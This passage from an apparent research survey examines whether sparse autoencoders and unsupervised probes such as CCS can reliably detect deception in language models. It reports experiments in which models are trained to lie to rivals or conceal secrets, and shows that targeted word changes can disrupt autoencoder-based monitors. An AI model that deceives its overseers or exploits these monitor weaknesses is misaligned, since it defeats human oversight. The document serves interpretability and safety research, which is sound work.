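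A mismatch between training and use can have a milder effect. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on Gemma's base model rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and further training on chats raised this to 0.98. The GPT-4o autoencoder was also trained on pre-training documents, and the researchers applied it to chats with later versions of the model. A mismatch therefore doesn't always make an autoencoder useless, but a researcher can't assume that its dictionary contains a given concept.

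The training text also affects how many features recur across seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that unfamiliar text leads to arbitrary features, so they trained autoencoders on text generated by the model itself. On Pythia 2.8B, two runs trained this way shared 29% of their features, compared with 22% for runs trained on either of two instruction datasets and 13% for a third. On Pythia 1.4B, though, the same two instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text. In a further test on five models, web text from the Pile collection did slightly better than the model's own text on all five. With only two seeds per condition, the smaller differences may be noise.

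The amount of training text also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a variant of TopK trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. For a classic autoencoder, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

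These figures may even overstate the match. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes for the classic type, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of features, that would be extremely unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. Using a different random seed for each run would probably lower the match further.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible, which contained more unusual activations. The varied samples made features easier to describe in 79% of comparisons but generally made the copies less accurate, so a dictionary with clearer descriptions does not necessarily represent the model more faithfully.

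### What does a synonym change?

A trained autoencoder is fixed, like a frozen probe, but small changes to a text can still alter which features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced one word in each text with a synonym. They tested five combinations of model and autoencoder, using models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. On average, only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. For both Gemma models, the overlap was lower with the larger autoencoder dictionary.

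Part of this may come from the cut-off between active and inactive features. Suppose three features have strengths of 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0, and the autoencoder keeps only the two strongest. If replacing a word with a synonym lowers the second feature's strength to 1.9, the third feature takes its place. The overlap between the active features before and after the change falls to 50%, even though the activation has barely changed.

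Li and colleagues tracked individual features, choosing the most and least active ones for each text, and none of them ever switched on or off in response to a synonym. This is encouraging for a monitor that relies on one strong feature. But these features are the hardest to switch, so the result is weak evidence about features near the cut-off.

Changes chosen to disrupt the features had a much larger effect. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, they reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%, and in most settings they could switch most of the targeted features. The model's own activations kept much of the information. After the changes, the miss rate of linear probes trained on labelled examples of broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful, rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

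Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's description is fragile even when the model's representation is not. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each probe detects one broad concept while the overlap measure includes every active feature, even trivial ones. Still, a monitor built on an autoencoder has an extra step that can fail. Haller and colleagues found that rewording can also degrade the activations, which an autoencoder can't repair.

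### Could different dictionaries be equally valid?

Disagreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that either is wrong. For example, positive amounts of three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reach any point in a plane, and so can positive amounts of three arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest arrows from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no arrows would match under the usual rule.

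Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this situation is common in language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changes the model's output smoothly. An autoencoder has to cover the loop with separate directions and can divide it in many ways. On this view, different seeds may give "different but equally valid decompositions", and researchers should study groups of features together.

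Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself could be recovered in every run.

The pattern is similar in GPT-2. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction worked about as well on other runs, so these features tend to occupy the same region. But the region is large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. A random region of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Finding the region also narrows the search much less than finding a plane would.

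There is also little mathematical reason to expect a unique dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same features as both samples grow, but only if the loss has a single best set of features and training finds it. More data can't ensure either condition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no obvious best point, and takes this as tentative evidence against a single correct decomposition.

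Conclusions about a whole network might hold despite this ambiguity. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports low similarity between dictionaries from different autoencoder seeds, but stable results about where causally important features are concentrated. However, that stability was measured across separately trained physics networks, not across autoencoder seeds. The result is suggestive, but a more direct test would keep the network fixed and check whether every dictionary leads to the same conclusion.

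For a safety monitor, a conclusion about a group of features would be something like "these 12 features together detect deception". A researcher could train several dictionaries, build a detector from each and compare how the detectors classify new texts. The detectors could agree even if no individual feature matched across dictionaries. They could also agree because every dictionary contains the same distractor, just as the CCS runs agreed because they all tracked Alice's opinion.

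### Choosing and naming a feature

Picking one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing the sign of a CCS probe. Picking one from a dictionary of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, about as many as Roger's perpendicular CCS probes would require.

A few labelled examples may not be enough to choose a feature reliably. If 2.1 million features each responded at random to half of all texts, about two of them would sort 20 examples perfectly by chance. Real features are not random, and most are inactive on most texts, but one can still match a small set of examples by chance. The researcher therefore needs to test a promising feature on examples that played no part in choosing it.

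Descriptions are an alternative to labels, but they can look convincing even when the features mean little. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly at predicting where they would fire. Comparing two seeds did distinguish the random model, because very few of its features recurred with the second seed.

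A feature's name can also be too broad. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction down into features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and similar styles. Only one of these features produces the opening word that causes the refusal. A researcher who saw the politeness feature fire on refusals might reasonably name it "refusal" and then get false alarms from polite answers. The same dictionary has no feature that marks confabulation, where a model makes up an answer, so careful naming would not have produced a detector for it.

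Larger dictionaries offer more candidate features but don't necessarily make it easier to choose among them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched features from image models to human-labelled concepts, then tested the matches by changing those attributes in the input. A larger dictionary could make features respond less faithfully to the changes.

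Even a well-chosen feature may not work on kinds of text other than those used to select it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looks for features in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question can be answered. Ordinary probes on the activations did better than these features on the kind of data used to select the features, and only some of the features transferred to other data.

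## What can a safety analysis conclude from an unsupervised probe?

An unsupervised probe can show that a model's activations differ between two groups of texts. An analyst needs further evidence to conclude that the model believes something, or is honest or safe. Much of that evidence depends on cases with known answers, which researchers had hoped to do without.

### From separated texts to a safe model

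Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests before submitting a program. An analyst fits CCS to a thousand such reports, using two versions of each, one with "Yes" attached and one with "No", and the probe puts this report in the "false" group. The analyst would like to conclude that the agent lied.

The analyst first has to show that the two groups differ in truth, since they might differ instead in how long the programs are or how confident the reports sound. Only reports that would be grouped differently by truth than by the other feature can show which it is, and somebody has to know whether those reports are true.

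Even a probe that tracks truth may not show what the *model* believes. Farquhar and colleagues' modest standard for knowledge requires that something in the model's weights cause it to make consistently successful predictions. Information that is present in an activation but has no effect doesn't meet this standard. So the analyst should change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the agent behaves differently, for example by going back to run the tests. The analyst also has to rule out that the direction represents someone else's beliefs, such as those of a person reading the report.

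Farquhar and colleagues count output as dishonest if it contradicts the knowledge encoded in the model. To show that a report is dishonest in this sense, an analyst needs a probe that has a known sign and is reliable on individual reports. High average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are lies, and the probe classifies 90% of the lies and 90% of the honest reports correctly. It will flag 9 lies and 99 honest reports, so only about 8% of the reports it flags will be lies.

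Honesty doesn't establish safety either. An agent could truthfully announce that it is about to delete a database, or sincerely believe that a harmful program is harmless. A truth probe provides no information about an agent's aims, so an analyst needs other evidence for those.

### Two features that agree on every honest example

An analysis can easily go wrong at the start of this chain, even with labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals in every test, then trained a labelled probe for the secret bit on ally conversations only.

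At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the secret bit on rival conversations averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked nearly all of them in the wrong order. This does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the probe may have tracked the answer the game requires instead of the secret bit. The two are always the same when the user is an ally, so the labels for those conversations fit both. They are opposites when the user is a rival, so the probe's AUROC for the required answer must be 1 − 0.006, or 0.994.

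Jayabahu then trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the true bit. It scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the model's activations still contained the true bit. This probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, so the better labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed labelled examples of lying, and a developer who has never caught a model lying won't have any.

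Another limitation is that the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may simply be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests it detected something the model had computed. However, no model lied reliably in this version.

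CCS would have the same ambiguity. On honest conversations, grouping by the true answer and grouping by the required answer give identical groups, so both achieve a low loss. Adding dishonest conversations would separate the two, but CCS might then detect whichever is more prominent.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also create a false alarm. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions about how to treat rivals. Labelled probes retrained on ally conversations for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With one instruction, both probes classified ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. An analyst who had checked them only on honest examples would have had no reason to prefer either. Frozen probes can mislead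 too. When Jayabahu moved one from the stated bit to the inferred bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### A worked case: harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applies CCS to a safety question. Its method, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses pairs of statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The researchers attach "Yes" and "No" to each statement, train an ordinary CCS probe on the results, and check whether the probe's outputs for the two statements are consistent with each other.

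Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ should be close to h⁺. The paper defines two scores:

Polar-Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

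Polar-Consistency is near zero when the outputs match as they should, and negative when the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts favour different statements. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe gives high outputs to both statements with the same ending. The first four rows of the table are simulated examples from the paper, and the last two come from applying the formulas to useless probes.

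| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar-Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
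| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that favours harmful statements gets almost the same scores as one that favours safe ones. Exchanging the safe and harmful statements in the formulas only swaps the two squared terms and reverses both signs, so neither score changes. Accuracy can't distinguish the two models either if someone has used the labels to choose the probe's sign. The scores therefore measure how coherently the probe separates the statements, but can't show which kind the model favours.

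A probe that always outputs zero gets an ideal result on both scores, even though it doesn't separate harmful statements from harmless ones. In the extended version of the paper, the researchers recommend reading both scores together with accuracy. That is sensible, but computing accuracy requires knowing which statements are harmful, so the full analysis is no longer unsupervised.

The tests covered 16 models, from a BERT model with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. In the larger models' layers that reached 75%, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. A perfectly consistent probe would get that score with outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 would get 0.50. So the probes in these layers typically did separate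 the two outputs, but not with much confidence.

A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", turning "Women are not suited for leadership roles" into "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". If the probe had relied only on the other words, its scores should have barely changed, but in the larger models Polar-Consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between the negation dataset and one that also contained freely reworded pairs changed these scores by only 0.030 and 0.073. The word "not" was also about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting it.

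This is good evidence that the probes respond to what the sentences mean, at least in the larger models. The strangeness of "ttt" could explain part of the change, but five other replacements, including "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy wherever it had been above 62.5%. The control worked less well on one DeBERTa model trained to detect hate speech, whose activations formed similar patterns with and without the real negation.

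These results don't show that a model is aligned. Instruction-tuned and specially trained models scored better, which the researchers interpret as improved internal alignment. But several of these models had been trained on hate speech or unsafe content, which should make them better at recognising harmful statements. A model needs this ability to refuse harmful requests, but could also use it to write propaganda.

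### Whose belief is it?

A language model learns to continue texts by many different people, and representing what those people believe helps it do this. Each person's beliefs are usually consistent. For example, someone who answers "Yes" to "Is the earth flat?" will answer "No" to "Is the earth round?". A probe that looks for consistency can therefore find a flat-earther's beliefs as easily as the model's own.

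In 2022, Burns suggested a way around this, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise. There may be only a few such features, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. With eight candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to identify the right one.

Researchers can tell the candidates apart only if the candidates disagree on questions whose answers the researchers know. A representation of the truth and a representation of what well-informed people believe will agree whenever those people are right. Separating the two requires cases that would fool well-informed people, as in the example of the diamond and the tampered camera. Without such cases, researchers might be unable to choose between even two candidates.

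Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list would be short. To predict internet text, a model could use separate features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They expect the problem to get worse in very capable systems, which might represent an agent almost identical to themselves but wrong about one crucial point, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason.

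Nobody has counted the candidate features. Roger's 20 perpendicular probes might all classify inputs the same way, and the probes that followed Alice's opinion may only have detected matching words. The disagreement about how many candidates there are is therefore based mostly on argument.

It is also unclear whether every model has beliefs of its own. One commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text contains only simulated people, and that the closest thing to its own knowledge would be a kind of average human opinion. Farquhar and his co-authors thought it moderately plausible that an AI agent stores its own knowledge differently from its models of others, but they tried and failed to find a property that would distinguish the two.

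An analyst who only wants correct answers can use a simulated expert's beliefs wherever the expert is right. But to accuse a model of lying, the analyst has to know that the belief belongs to the model, or at least to the character that is speaking. The reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* show how hard that can be to establish, since the model may have been playing a character that believed what it said. Similar changes occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of a conversation about consciousness, so they don't depend on the model's side being scripted.

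When Farquhar and four of his five co-authors polled themselves in December 2023, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS found with what the model said. These figures are expert judgments, and the 70% figure leaves considerable room for newer methods.

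### Models with known answers

Researchers can test a method properly by building a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* does this with 96 models, made by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. These models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, but make mistakes that are meant to be plausible when it mentions Bob. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the answer for Bob depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

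This design lets researchers check whether a model still represents the knowledge before they attribute a failure to the probe. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's texts recovered 98% of the gap between Bob's errors and correct knowledge, so the models still represented the right answers. The best labelled probe recovered 89% of the gap when trained only on Alice's texts. CCS and CRC-TPC did worse, particularly when they used all the texts, and the researchers concluded that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

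But the probes may be useful for the more modest task of flagging unusual behaviour. One detector used the probes' outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions as a baseline, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. It required no examples of Bob's errors. With CCS probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with about 0.94 for probes trained with labels.

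Such an alarm supports only the conclusion that the model is processing a question unusually. It avoids the sign problem, because reversing a probe's direction doesn't change how unusual its outputs are. The main worry is that the detector may respond only to the unfamiliar name "Bob". On the three datasets where the models' behaviour for Bob and Alice differed least, the detector based on CCS probes scored only 0.69 to 0.73. This suggests that it responds mostly to the changed behaviour, though the name may also contribute.

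Some newer test models are explicitly trained to conceal information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the secret was best exposed by a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, without needing access to activations. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Sparse autoencoders and other tools that read activations could reveal the word, but so could methods that used only the model's text. A probe should therefore outperform text-only methods before an analyst relies on it.

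Researchers trained the secrets or errors into all of these models. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might represent its lies differently, so success on these tests is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a probe.

### Labelled deception probes

The practical alternative is to train a probe on labelled examples of deception. In a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, the researcher gives the model the same factual statement under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The researcher then trains a linear probe to identify which prompt the model received, excluding the last few tokens of the statement from the probe's input so that it can't simply detect whether the statement is true.

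*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. But in the paper's own tests on Gemma 2 9B, probes using the same prompts did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On one dataset, where the model had an incentive to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

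The researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out why performance varied. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation, while the layer explained 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%. Labelled probes are therefore also sensitive to wording, although their sensitivity comes from how the researcher defines deception.

Choosing a single better prompt raised the average score only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset, aimed at a specific kind of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised it to 0.797. That figure is an upper limit because the researchers used the test results to choose the prompts. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. For nine of the ten test datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored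 at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contained the information, and the other probes failed mainly because they did not transfer to the test datasets.

A high score also does not prove that a probe detects lies. Jayabahu trained similar probes and applied them to responses that made no claim about the secret bit. The probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, although there was no lie to detect. Probes of this type may also respond to fiction and role-play.

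Even so, labels help a safety team improve a probe. If the probe raises a false alarm on fiction, the team knows which kind of examples to add to the training set, and it can test the new probe on a held-out set of lies. A team with an unsupervised probe would have to collect labels before it could measure any improvement.

### A test protocol

An analyst who still wants to use an unsupervised probe can run a series of checks, each for a particular failure. The last column matters because a probe can pass any one of these checks and still be wrong.

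| Check | Failure it detects | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score many random probes | Training adds nothing, because random directions do as well | The trained probe may track a feature that happens to match truth |
| Train with many seeds | The random start decides the answer | Every seed may find the same distractor |
| Use several question templates | The wording around a statement decides what the probe finds | All the templates may contain the same distractor |
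| Read several layers and tokens | The result depends on one reading point | Every reading point may contain the same distractor |
| Plant a distractor | The probe follows whatever is most prominent | A natural distractor may have a stronger effect |
| Paraphrase the statements | The probe depends on surface wording | Stance or a speaker's opinion survives paraphrasing |
| Test models with known answers | The probe follows the model's output or a character's view | Real deception may differ from deception that researchers trained |
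| Intervene on the activations | The direction has no effect on behaviour | A change in behaviour may have nothing to do with truth |

The sign of each probe should come from a separate set of easy questions, never from the test answers. The same questions can also help choose a layer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* proposes taking the earliest layer that achieves 95% of the best layer's gain over chance. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the gain over chance (0.50) is 0.40, so the analyst takes the first layer that reaches 0.88. The researchers prefer early layers because probes on later ones sometimes switched to tracking the model's output.

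Testing several templates can also reveal a simple way to improve a probe. On Mistral 7B, mixing many prompt formats eliminated CCS's advantage. When every format ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52% of the gap on Bob's hard questions and CRC-TPC recovered 64%. A fixed closing question may help by making truth more prominent, but it is only one wording, so the analyst should try others.

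The analyst should test both a frozen probe and a retrained one against the planted distractor, since either can fail while the other works. Farquhar and colleagues recommend scoring such probes on the distractor as well as on the correct answers, because the analyst can't tell from an accuracy of 50% what the probe has learned.

Interventions are the hardest check to interpret. Jayabahu pushed activations along the direction that best revealed the secret bit, in the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model that lied because of an instruction, this direction was a better detector than the ally-only probe's direction but changed the answers less. So a direction can be good for reading information without being the one the model uses. A large effect isn't conclusive either, since pushing every activation the same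 way might only make the model give one answer more often. The analyst should compare the effect on true and false statements, and repeat the test with pushes of the same strength in random directions. The effect of steering can also change during a conversation, so a test on short prompts may not be enough.

The report should then give the results case by case. In this invented example, an analyst trains four CCS probes with different seeds and tests them on 100 statements, 94 about routine facts and 6 about whether the agent concealed something. All four probes classify every routine statement correctly. The table shows their results on the other six.

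| Statement about concealment | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each of the four probes is right about three of the six statements about concealment and all of the other 94, so each has an accuracy of 97%. Any two of them agree on 96 of the 100 statements. Despite these high figures, the probes split two against two on every statement about concealment, so a majority vote gives no answer on any of them. Picking the probe with the lowest loss gives one that is right about only half of those six statements.

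The analyst can see these ties without knowing the correct answers, and should report no finding for those six statements. If all four probes had agreed, the analyst would still need to check them using the planted distractors and the models with known answers, because probes can also agree on a distractor.
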